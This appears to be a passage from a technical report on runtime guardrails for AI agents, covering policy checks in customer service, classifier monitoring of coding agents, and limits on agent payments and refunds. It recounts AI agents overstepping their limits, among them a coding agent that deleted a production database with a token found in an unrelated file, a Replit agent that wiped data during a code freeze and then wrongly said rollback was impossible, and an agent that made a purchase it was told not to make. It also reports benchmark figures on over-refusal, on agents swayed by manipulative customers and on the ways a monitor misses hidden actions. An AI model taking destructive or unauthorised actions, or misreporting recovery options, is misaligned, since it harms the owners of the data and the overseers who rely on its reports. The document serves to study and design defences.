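The dialogue can show that a customer consented to a cancellation, because she consents by saying "yes, cancel it", but confirming that she is a Gold member requires the records. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that gives members a discount. When a customer mentioned her Gold membership along with her customer number, nearly every model they tried relied on her statement and didn't look up her membership.

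Consent is hard to detect in a conversation. Kang and colleagues point out that PCAS, a rule-based system by Palumbo and colleagues, searches the messages for words from a hand-made list. Such a search could miss "go for it" and accept "yes, I see, but don't cancel yet" as consent. A language model handles both replies better, though it can also misread them, as LEANGUARD's simulated confirmation screen did.

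### The price of missing history

An appendix to the PolicyGuard paper calculates how much a guardrail loses by ignoring the conversation. Let A be the proposed call and H the history, meaning the dialogue and the earlier tool results. Let Y be 1 if the call is permitted and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that it is permitted, given H and A. A guardrail that sees only A gives a score g between 0 and 1, and its penalty is (Y − g)², the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts.

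For any particular history, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (p − g)².

The guardrail can't change the first part. It can reduce the second by choosing g well, but it must use the same g for every history that leads to the same call. The best choice is the average of p over those histories, and what remains is the variance of p. The lowest possible penalty is therefore

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)],

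where E is the average over all cases and Var(p | A) is the variance of p among histories with the same call.

Suppose identical booking calls follow a customer's confirmation half the time. The history would show whether the customer confirmed, so with it p is always 1 or 0 and the first term is zero. Without it, the best score is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25. The same even split gives the one-half bound on accuracy. If 90 percent of the calls follow a confirmation, the penalty drops to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the penalty for missing history is smaller when violations are rare.

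Kang and colleagues use the second term to argue for reading the dialogue. The first term is an equally good reason to read the records. In the refund example, all four versions have the same history and the same call, but only one is permitted. If they are equally common, p is ¼ and the first term is ¼ × ¾, or about 0.19. Even a guardrail with the complete history cannot reduce this term until somebody queries the database.

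The theorem applies to a guardrail that reads only the call, so it does not cover ToolGuard, whose database queries already remove some of the uncertainty.

### Customers who adapt their story

The dialogue is also the part of the evidence that a dishonest customer controls. In one test by Kang and colleagues, customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved a forbidden request. PolicyGuard's score on the refusal tasks fell from 24 to 21 out of 24, still above the unguarded agent's 18.

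*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses more persistent customers. A language model plays a customer who wants an online shop to do something its policy forbids, but who doesn't know the policy. When the shop's agent refuses, the customer changes tactics. She may say that another agent already approved the request, that the shop's record is out of date or that she will complain to a manager.

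In one scenario, the customer wants her refund on a new gift card, sent to an outside email address, without the approval the policy requires. In the matching honest scenario, she wants it on a gift card already on her account. The agent fails the attack scenario if it uses a forbidden tool or if the database doesn't end in the correct state. Many attacks end with the customer accepting a permitted alternative, so an agent that resists the fraud but then refuses everything else also fails.

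Two runtime defences lowered the failure rate by only 8.35 to 9.41 percent on average. They didn't consistently improve a combined score that credits safe refusals only to the extent that the agent completes the matching honest tasks. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be excessive caution.

The failure rate rose by a further 17.01 percent when the customer first made an unrelated, honest request in the same conversation. A guardrail that reads the whole dialogue would also read this friendly exchange, and might become less strict because of it. A query that checks whether the new gift card is approved would return the same answer however pleasant the customer had been.

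### Permitted tools used in forbidden ways

A shop can't stop these frauds by banning the refund tool, because honest customers need it. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) built a test set, PolicyGym, around this difficulty. Every forbidden call in it uses a tool that the policy allows. For example, an agent may be allowed to transfer only up to $500 at a time. Other rules concern time windows, access to other people's records and actions that need two approvals.

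The guardrail receives the user's request, the proposed call, the policy and the relevant state of the database before the action. It therefore has both dialogue and records, although the dialogue is much shorter than a customer-service conversation.

Shang and colleagues compared three arrangements on 535 attacks and 535 harmless requests.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests blocked |
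|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt, no guardrail | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-14B as a guardrail, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as a guardrail, after ten rounds of training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Training more than halved the number of successful attacks but doubled the number of false blocks. After training, about one attack in twelve still succeeded against a guardrail that had the state in its input.

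A rule-checking program might have done better, at least on these cases, because Shang and colleagues kept only test cases that their own rule checker could decide. They recommend using such checks directly where they are complete. They trained a model for companies whose written policies nobody has turned into code.

### Matching each rule to its evidence

A guardrail can check some rules from the dialogue alone. For example, an airline agent must offer travel insurance before it makes a booking, and the customer must accept or decline. As with checked bags, records can't show the offer or the customer's answer before the booking exists. A guardrail that can't read the messages has to either block every booking or ignore the rule.

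Other rules don't depend on what the customer says. For example, an agent may move a customer to a new flight only if that flight's status is "available". If the agent looked up the status ten minutes ago and the flight was already full, a guardrail can use that result to reject the change. To approve the change, the guardrail should query the status again just before the tool call runs.

Many changes can be checked only against both the dialogue and the records. Suppose a customer agrees to pay an extra $80 for a new flight with the card on her profile. Her agreement is in the dialogue, while the current price and the card are in the airline's databases. If the price rises to $95 before the agent makes the change, a guardrail that reads only the dialogue finds her consent, and one that reads only the records finds a valid card and an available seat. Neither can detect that she hasn't agreed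 to pay $95, because that requires comparing the $80 in the dialogue with the $95 in the records.

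## Coding agents that delete production data

The airline and retail agents could act only through tools a developer had written for them. A coding agent, which writes and tests software, usually has a command line as well. It can run any program on the machine and send requests to any outside service whose password it finds there, so a guardrail has to check commands that nobody listed in advance.

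On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and customers. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on Railway, which hosts software for other companies.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the company's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he published a day after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers get them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.

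To do this, the agent needed an API token, a secret string that a program sends in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway one request with the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID (beginning `3d2c42fb`). Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data, the live data that customers rely on.

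When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one is consistent with the request, which doesn't name an environment.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have used a token with less access. Crane created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. He says every Railway token has full power over everything. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment. Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

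A token that worked only in staging would have saved the database. Abdelwahab describes tokens that work only in certain places, but he doesn't say that they also limit which actions are allowed there. If Crane needed to change the domains of his live services, a production token could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

They also give different accounts of the backups. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared with it. He restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

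Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site and later recovered all of the data. He adds that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent from Replit, a service that builds apps from a user's descriptions, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, according to a post by Lemkin that The Stack reproduces. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data.

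The app was a demo, but it held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit was then using one database for previews, testing and production, so a guardrail could not have distinguished live data from test data by looking up the database's environment.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks and a planning mode that doesn't change the live code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database.

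An agent could still destroy live data indirectly by deleting a column in the development database. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies changes in that database's structure, including deleted columns and tables, to the production database.

### Where the deciding facts were

Deleting a volume is routine when it holds old test data. The table lists five facts that separate a harmless deletion from a ruinous one. The fact about the freeze comes from the Replit case, and the other four come from PocketOS.

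| Deciding fact | In the transcript? | In the call? | Who held the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production or staging | Only that the task was in staging | No, just an ID | Railway |
| What depended on the volume | Apparently not | No | Railway for connected services, PocketOS for its customers |
| A backup stored elsewhere | No | No | Railway |
| What the token could do | Only which file it came from | No, just a secret string | Railway |
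| A freeze in force | Yes, if Lemkin told the agent, as he says he did | No | Lemkin |

The transcript was misleading about the first fact because the task concerned staging. A guardrail that read only the conversation could easily have assumed, as the agent did, that the volume belonged to staging too. Querying Railway with the volume's ID should have corrected this assumption.

An environment label can also be wrong or incomplete. Deleting a volume labelled "staging" does just as much damage if a live service reads from it. A list of the services connected to the volume is better evidence, and Crane argues that Railway should have shown a warning with that list before deleting anything.

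Whether a usable backup existed was the hardest fact to establish. According to Railway's documentation, deleting a volume would also delete its backups, and the dashboard seemed to confirm afterwards that they were gone, but a usable copy existed all along. At Replit, the agent made a false statement about backups. A guardrail should therefore check for backups in the system that stores them, and also check whether anyone has tested a restore.

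A guardrail that read only the transcript could have prevented the Replit deletion, because Lemkin's instructions ruled out any change. In a larger company, such a freeze might be recorded in a release calendar that the agent and its guardrail have no access to.

The PocketOS transcript did contain one clear warning. The agent had taken a token from a file unrelated to its task. A guardrail could have blocked the call for that reason alone, without any information about the volume.

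### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, normally asks the user to approve each command, and users approve nearly all of them. In March 2026, a month before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a classifier decides instead. Cursor is a different product, so running a Claude model in it doesn't include this classifier.

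Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a language model that judges whether to block the agent's calls. Read-only tools skip the classifier, and so do edits to files inside the project, because developers can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the call, it considers the same input again and writes out its reasoning.

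The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and, according to Anthropic's documentation, the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote so that the agent can't argue for a bad call, and removes tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

Anthropic acknowledges that removing the results has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

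Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, but the classifier became worse at catching agents that overstepped. Anthropic suspects that the shorter transcript worked better because it is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. Giving a guardrail more text can therefore make it less effective, even when some of the text is relevant.

Auto mode would probably have blocked the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic describes a similar case from its own records, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, and the classifier has a rule against doing that. The classifier would have been less able to recognise the volume as production data. According to the documentation, it treats a host or namespace as sensitive by default if the name contains "prod" or "production", unless the user lists the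 real targets. The request to Railway contained neither word.

#### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The classifier also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

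In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had authorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier treats the request as permission to overwrite the history. A database query wouldn't fix this mistake, because the transcript already contained everything the user said.

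In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on harder cases by writing 128 requests in which permitted and forbidden targets had similar names. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812 on a system that also contains jobs for other tickets and other people.

Among the 160 actions it judged, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the permitted ones. These rates add up to 102 percent, so on these cases the classifier did no better than the coin flip in the refund example.

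The sum doesn't prove that missing records caused the errors. Some targets had names that showed who owned them, and the classifier could have compared those names with the request. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17 percent, which comes from everyday work rather than deliberately close cases. A company whose users often give vague instructions about similar-looking resources should still expect more errors than Anthropic's figures suggest.

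The agent made another 93 changes by editing project files, which the classifier never checks, and 51 of these changes were forbidden. For instance, when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. Including these edits, auto mode missed 81 percent of forbidden actions. Few real projects keep their job records in an editable file, so this part of the result may not apply widely.

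#### Adding facts to the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives several facts, including the current status of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved changes. A check also determines whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there.

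Some of these additions followed a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings and new rules for handling data. Anthropic made both changes together, so the test doesn't show how much each one helped, but the company mainly credits the added information.

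Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer at PocketOS would. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

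### Commands that hide what they do

The PocketOS request at least contained the word `volumeDelete`, but many destructive commands look harmless. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers type to remove old build files and compile a program again. The project's Makefile determines what "clean" removes, so the same command can delete the build folder in one project and the source code with its entire history in another.

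A guardrail that reads only the command receives the same text both times. It could open the Makefile, but the Makefile might run a script that runs a compiled program, which is much harder to read.

Watching what programs do avoids this problem. Every program has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks these requests in the core of Linux. A rule against deleting a folder then applies whether the agent deletes it directly or a script does so three steps later.

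ActPlane can also track events over time. A program that reads a file of secrets gets a label, which passes to the files it writes and the programs it starts. A rule can stop anything with that label from connecting to the internet. Another rule might allow the agent to save its work to the project's history only if the tests have passed since its last edit.

#### The benchmark

Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects. For each rule, a coding agent produced five sequences of actions, 190 in total. Two followed the rule, one broke it directly, one broke it through a script written earlier, and one broke it through a file that seemed harmless.

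ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of the 114 violations. Three systems that check tool calls detected between 34 and 40 percent. One was a language model, one matched patterns in the text of the call, and one tracked how data moved between tools. All three did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones, because the forbidden action never appeared in the call.

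ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 sequences that followed the rules, compared with 24 to 28 for the other three systems. A language model had translated the projects' written rules into ActPlane's format, and in 17 of the 18 cases its version was too broad. Some of the missed violations occurred because a rule was too narrow. When the model could revise its rules after learning what they had missed, detection rose to 94.7 percent. Detection would probably be lower on new cases, because the retest used the same violations that had prompted the revisions.

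When ActPlane sent the agent an explanation after a detection, the agent complied in 97.7 percent of cases, compared with 31.4 percent when it received only a generic refusal.

#### Running the command first

Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, checks the effects of a command before deciding whether to keep them. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there and lists what the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect. A language model compares this list with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

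Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper let harm through in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35.3 percent for the best of six existing systems. Caper also blocked 1 percent of the safe versions. Approvers that read only text tended to treat the two versions alike.

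Caper can undo only what happens inside the workspace, so it cuts off the network while the command runs and reports any attempt to connect. At PocketOS, the approving model would have received the text of the request and a report of a failed connection to Railway. It could have blocked the call on that basis, but the report would not have shown what was on the volume.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar limit in a separate test on office tasks. ActPlane prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. Some of the other 28 were changes to a database inside another service, which the operating-system checks didn't cover.

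### What the data is worth

Even a complete list of a command's effects doesn't show how much the affected data matters. Suppose a guardrail detects that a command will delete a four-gigabyte file. The operating system can supply the file's size, owner and last-modified date, but these don't show whether the file is left over from an old test or is the only copy of three months of bookings.

Somebody has to record that information where a guardrail can use it. One of the projects that Zheng and colleagues studied forbids agents to delete anything in a certain folder, and its rule includes the explanation that the folder is the company's cloud storage itself. The operating system would treat it like any other folder, so ActPlane could protect it only because a developer had written this down.

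Railway could have checked which services used the PocketOS volume and whether another backup existed, but it couldn't have known that people would be waiting for rental cars the next morning. A host doesn't need to know what data is worth if it makes deletion reversible. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours before erasing them, but it carried out deletion requests sent by software immediately. Abdelwahab writes that Railway introduced the same delay for those requests after the incident.

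Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. If the delay had been in place, he could have undone the deletion himself and probably restored service that afternoon. But the delay covers only deletions. If an agent with the same token had changed a few hundred return dates in the bookings, there would have been no deleted volume to restore, and PocketOS might not have noticed until customers complained.

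## Payments and refunds that are harmful only in total

A shop can lose money even if a guardrail checks every refund against the right order, because some rules limit the total a customer may receive. No single conversation breaks such a rule.

### Seven refunds in three days

Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $200 per call. A person has to approve any refund that would bring a customer's 30-day total above $500. Over three days, a fraudster opens seven chats from three accounts. Each chat is about a different order, and every claim is below $200. In the table, "block" means the refund waits for a person's approval.

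| Chat | Account | Claim | Amount | Guardrail reads one chat | Reads the account's refunds | Reads linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | A | Parcel never arrived | $180 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2, Monday | B | Lamp arrived cracked | $150 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 3, Tuesday | A | Boots fell apart | $190 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 4, Tuesday | C | Item missing from the box | $185 | Allow | Allow | Block |
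| 5, Tuesday | A | Kettle doesn't heat | $175 | Allow | Block | Block |
| 6, Wednesday | B | Coat has a torn lining | $195 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 7, Wednesday | C | Parcel never arrived | $175 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Paid without review | | | | $1,250 | $1,075 | $330 |

A guardrail that reads only one chat at a time allows all seven refunds. Looking up each order wouldn't change this, because none of the orders has an earlier refund.

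When the guardrail can read the account's refund history, it stops chat 5 because account A has already received $370 and another $175 would bring its total to $545. Accounts B and C stay below $500.

The last guardrail also has records showing that the three accounts share a phone or a card, so it adds their refunds together. After Monday the total is $330, and every later claim would push it above $500.

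Even with this guardrail, the shop pays out $330, because there was no pattern to find on Monday. A running total limits the loss but doesn't detect the lie. If the limit is L and the fraudster has n accounts that the shop can't link, he can still take up to n × L. With ten such accounts, he could take up to $5,000 a month.

Lowering the cap on each call would help less than it seems. With a cap of $50, the fraudster would claim for cheaper items in more chats, and an honest customer with a torn $195 coat would have to wait for a person to review the claim.

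The records also aren't enough to determine whether the claims are false. A family that shares a card and loses several parcels in one courier's van fire would have much the same history as someone making false claims. The total determines whether the shop's limit applies, but somebody then has to call the courier to check whether the parcels were lost.

### Adding up refunds correctly

Payment companies use the term "velocity check" for a limit on the amount or number of payments over time. If the shop resets its totals on the first of each month, a customer can receive $500 on 31 May and another $500 on 1 June. A rolling window of 30 days prevents this, but the check then needs the date of every refund as well as the total.

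Simultaneous chats cause a different problem. Suppose the customer with account A has received $370 and asks for $120 in each of two open chats. Each check reads the current total of $370, calculates a new total of $490 and approves the request. The customer gets another $240, which brings the actual total to $610.

An AWS post, reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Technical deep dive* (2026), describes a solution for agents that spend money. Before making a payment, the system deducts the amount from the budget in a single step that no other payment can interrupt. If the payment succeeds, the deduction becomes final, and if it fails, the money returns to the budget.

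In the refund example, the first chat would reserve $120 and raise the total to $490. The second chat would then calculate a total of $610 and stop. However, an honest claim may have to wait because of a pending refund that later fails.

### One invoice paid twice

An agent pays a supplier's invoice for $1,800. The payment provider makes the transfer, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The agent receives a timeout error and tries again, so the supplier gets $3,600.

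Both transfers have the right payee, amount and invoice number. The transcript available to the guardrail shows an error followed by a sensible second attempt. The second transfer is a duplicate payment if the first went through, but only the provider has that information. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* lists repeated payment after an unexpected retry among the risks of letting agents spend money.

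The usual protection is what payment companies call an idempotency key, a unique key like the one WTB uses for actions in outside systems. When a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the first result and moves no money. The payments company Primer describes the key in its *Create a payment* documentation as a way to retry without charging or refunding a customer twice. LEANGUARD uses a more cautious method, a dispatch reservation, which holds back the second attempt until somebody knows what happened to the first.

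The key works only if it stays the same on a retry and changes for a new payment. Ordinary code should create it before the first attempt and save it, because a model that writes a new key on each retry could let a duplicate payment through. Primer's key and the equivalent field in AWS's *ProcessPayment* are also optional.

This mistake is easy to make in code too. The sample in AWS's *Create a payment session* opens a $100 budget for an agent and generates a new random key inside the request. A program that reran this code after a timeout could open a second $100 budget.

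A shop can also build the key from its own records, for example "refund-4471". For the duplicate refund of order 4471 at the start of this report, the shop would send the same key from both chats, and the provider would pay only once if it still had the key on file. But a customer who returns two items from one order is due two refunds, so the key would have to include the item.

Matching on payee and amount would be cruder, because someone who buys the same $4 coffee twice in a morning has made two real purchases. Keys don't help with the seven refunds either, since each is a new payment.

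### Fake photographs and real order histories

If a shop asked for a photo of the cracked lamp in chat 2, the photo would be weak evidence because image generators can fake one. According to Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising*, the fraud-detection company Forter stopped a ring that had abused instant refunds worth $800,000. Its members bought cheap items, generated pictures of them broken, and kept both the goods and the refunds. A cap of $200 per call would not have prevented this, because 4,000 refunds of $200 also total $800,000.

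Sometimes a forgery contains errors that give it away, though a shop can't count on every forger making them. Dataconomy's *Retailers struggle to spot AI doctored images in refund requests* (2025) describes a buyer who sent a seller AI-made video of crabs. The crabs had the wrong number of legs and changed sex between clips, and police detained the buyer.

In a webinar that the payments news site The Paypers hosted and summarised, Pablo Stobbia, fraud manager at the jewellery company Pandora, described customers who return the wrong item in place of a diamond or gold one and support the claim with a manipulated photo. Besides the photo, Pandora considers the customer's order history, behaviour and chargebacks, which are payments a bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them. A long order history is much harder to fake quickly than a photo, but Stobbia gave no figures for how well this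 approach works.

Chargebacks are useful for judging one customer, but they are a poor measure of how much refund abuse a shop has. Stripe's *Refund abuse* explains that an abuser gets the money through the shop's ordinary refund process, without involving the bank or the card network. There is often no record of anything unusual. A shop with few chargebacks may therefore still have a serious refund problem.

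The two records also need to be connected. Ravelin, another fraud-prevention company, warns that when a shop refuses a claim, the customer can send the same fake evidence to the card issuer. The issuer may not have the refund history that made the shop suspicious, so the guardrail's correct refusal can still lead to a chargeback.

#### How common is it?

Most of the figures come from companies that sell fraud prevention, so they benefit if the problem seems large. Ravelin's *Refund abuse is too easy to do* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,200 consumers. Of those who admitted trying refund abuse, 98 percent said they had succeeded, and 46 percent said it worked every time. People whose attempts failed may be less willing to admit them, which would inflate both numbers.

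In a separate survey of over 1,500 merchants, Ravelin (2026) found that 64 percent had experienced AI-enabled fraud or abuse in the past year. The Paypers cites the same report for the narrower claim that two-thirds have seen AI-generated refund evidence. That claim may come from another question in the survey, or The Paypers may have reworded the 64 percent finding.

A survey for Riskified, also a vendor, found that nearly half of 2,091 consumers use generative AI to help with return or refund claims, according to SalesTechStar's *Return Abuse Goes Mainstream*. This can include asking a chatbot to write a polite complaint about a lamp that really broke. A guardrail that treated AI-written text as a sign of fraud would block many honest customers.

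### How much history current designs use

Several companies have published designs that give an agent's payment checks some memory. *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes American Express's version, which the company calls tool-sequence guardrails. AWS sells AgentCore payments, a service that lets agents pay for data and online tools. Google started the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents. Its current rules are in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

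| Design | History the check uses | Span |
|---|---|---|
| American Express's sequence guardrails | Completed steps, workflow state, number of attempts | One workflow |
| AWS's AgentCore payments | Money already spent or reserved | One session of 15 minutes to 8 hours |
| AP2's mandates | Earlier payments under the same permission | The life of that permission |

#### Steps within one workflow

The American Express design checks that the required steps have happened before the next one runs. For a transfer, the agent must verify the customer's identity, validate the account and get approval, in that order. If the agent tries to make the transfer before getting approval, the guardrail blocks the call and returns the name of the missing step. The guardrail can also limit how often the agent repeats an action.

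All seven refunds would pass because the agent can complete every step properly in each chat. The post describes no check on other conversations. A limit of one transfer per workflow would stop the second payment to the supplier, but it would also stop a retry if the first transfer had really failed. American Express presents the design as a pattern and reports no test results.

A completed step is also only as good as the check behind it, as the correct codes in the Instagram takeovers showed.

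#### Budgets for one session

AWS made AgentCore payments generally available on 18 August 2026 (*AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). The service is meant for very small payments, often a few cents. Before the agent starts, the application opens a payment session with an expiry time and an optional spending limit. The agent can't extend the session or raise the limit.

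In AWS's example, an analyst's agent has $10 to research a company's shares. It buys financial data for $0.50, a supply-chain report for $1.20 and a set of benchmarks for $0.80, which leaves $7.50. Ordinary code checks the budget, so a web page that leads the agent to try to spend more can't change the result of the check.

The limit covers one session, which AWS describes as the payment context for a single agent interaction. AWS's *CreatePaymentSession* allows sessions of 15 to 480 minutes, and AWS's *SessionLimits* lists only one limit, the maximum spend per session. An older AWS preview guide, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, mentions budget controls for users and agents, but the limit it describes is also per session.

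If an application opens a new session with a $100 limit every hour, its agent can spend $2,400 a day without breaking a limit, provided the user's wallet holds that much. The service logs spending across sessions, so a developer could add up a user's recent payments and refuse to open another session once they pass some total. This check would take little code, but the developer has to think to add it.

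#### Permission signed by the user

AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. If the user is present, she approves the exact purchase. Otherwise she signs an open mandate with conditions, and the agent later attaches a closed mandate for a specific purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. Ordinary code has to check that the closed mandate meets the conditions of the open one.

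Most conditions concern a single payment, such as a list of allowed shops or a maximum price. Two of them need history. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a recurrence rule limits how often the agent may pay, and a budget rule requires that

amount requested + amounts already approved under the mandate ≤ budget.

Suppose a user lets an agent buy office supplies whenever needed, for up to $200 at a time and $1,000 in total. After five purchases of $190, the agent has spent $950. A sixth $190 purchase is within the $200 limit but would bring the total to $1,140, so a check against the total limit refuses it. A verifier that receives only the sixth mandate can confirm that the signature is genuine and every field is correct, but it can't detect that the purchase would exceed the total limit.

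Some party therefore has to keep a running total. AP2 makes the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and any card network involved responsible for checking conditions. Not every implementation checks them yet. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present*, documentation from a small vendor, says that the vendor's checker records budget and recurrence rules as evidence but does not enforce them across payments.

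Units can also cause errors. AP2 gives payment amounts in cents, so $199 is 19,900, but its sample budget is 1000.00 with no unit stated. A program that compared the two numbers directly would refuse the $199 purchase.

#### Using the same mandate twice

A retry can also reuse a mandate. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay examine cases where an agent resends a valid mandate, or an attacker finds one in a log and redirects it to another merchant. The signature is still valid in both cases.

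Their verifier accepts each mandate only once. It also ties each mandate to one task, agent, merchant and type of action by including a hash, a short fingerprint of those details, in the signed data. In a simulation, it stopped every attack, while a basic verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none. Each check took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second.

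The basic verifier had no way to recognise these attacks, so it was certain to score zero. The more useful result is that the verifier needs to store a used mandate only until it expires, so its storage doesn't grow with the whole payment history. Tracking a 30-day refund total requires keeping records for much longer.

AP2's current rules forbid an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. This is meant to stop the agent from making several purchases under one permission. But the rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. A record of used mandates kept by the wallet or payment processor would be safer.

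#### Records at different companies

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, Fortune, 2026) describes a harder case. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task.

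The retailer could not have known from its own records to refuse the order. The user may have given the agent access to her account weeks earlier, and that access still worked. The order should have been refused because she had told the agent not to buy, but that instruction was only in her conversation with the agent, which the agent's provider holds and the retailer cannot see.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn the instruction into a signed rule, which the user approves and the retailer verifies at checkout. Every company's records would include a reference number for the task. AP2 supplies part of this, and a retailer that required a valid mandate could refuse the shirt purchase. But AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss after a dispute, or how long each company must keep its evidence.

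### Honest customers with suspicious histories

Running totals are easy to explain to a customer. Many shops also use fraud scores, which combine facts such as the age of the account, recent refunds and shared cards into one estimate of risk. The shop reviews or refuses the claim if the score is above some threshold.

Even a fairly accurate score can flag mostly honest people, because fraud is rare. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 refund claims are fraudulent, and the score flags 80 percent of those and 3 percent of the honest ones. It catches 160 fraudulent claims but also flags 294 honest ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged claims are honest.

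Some honest customers will be flagged again and again. A woman in a building where thieves take parcels from the hallway has more missing deliveries than her neighbours across the street. If the shop counts each refused claim as evidence against her, the shop's own mistakes worsen her score.

At The Paypers' webinar, speakers objected to opaque scores because fraud teams can't understand or challenge them. The customer is in an even weaker position because she doesn't know which facts went into the score. An agent that receives only "risk 0.87" can't tell her what evidence would help. Giving her the exact rule would be fairer, but a fraudster who learns that the limit is $500 will stop at $499. Sending flagged claims to a person who can read the underlying records avoids some false blocks but slows the refund.

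The abuse can also harm customers who never receive a score. The Riskified survey reports that merchants are tightening return policies and shortening the time allowed for returns. These changes affect everyone, so a check that finds the few repeat abusers may harm honest customers less than a stricter rule for everyone.

### The privacy cost of linking accounts

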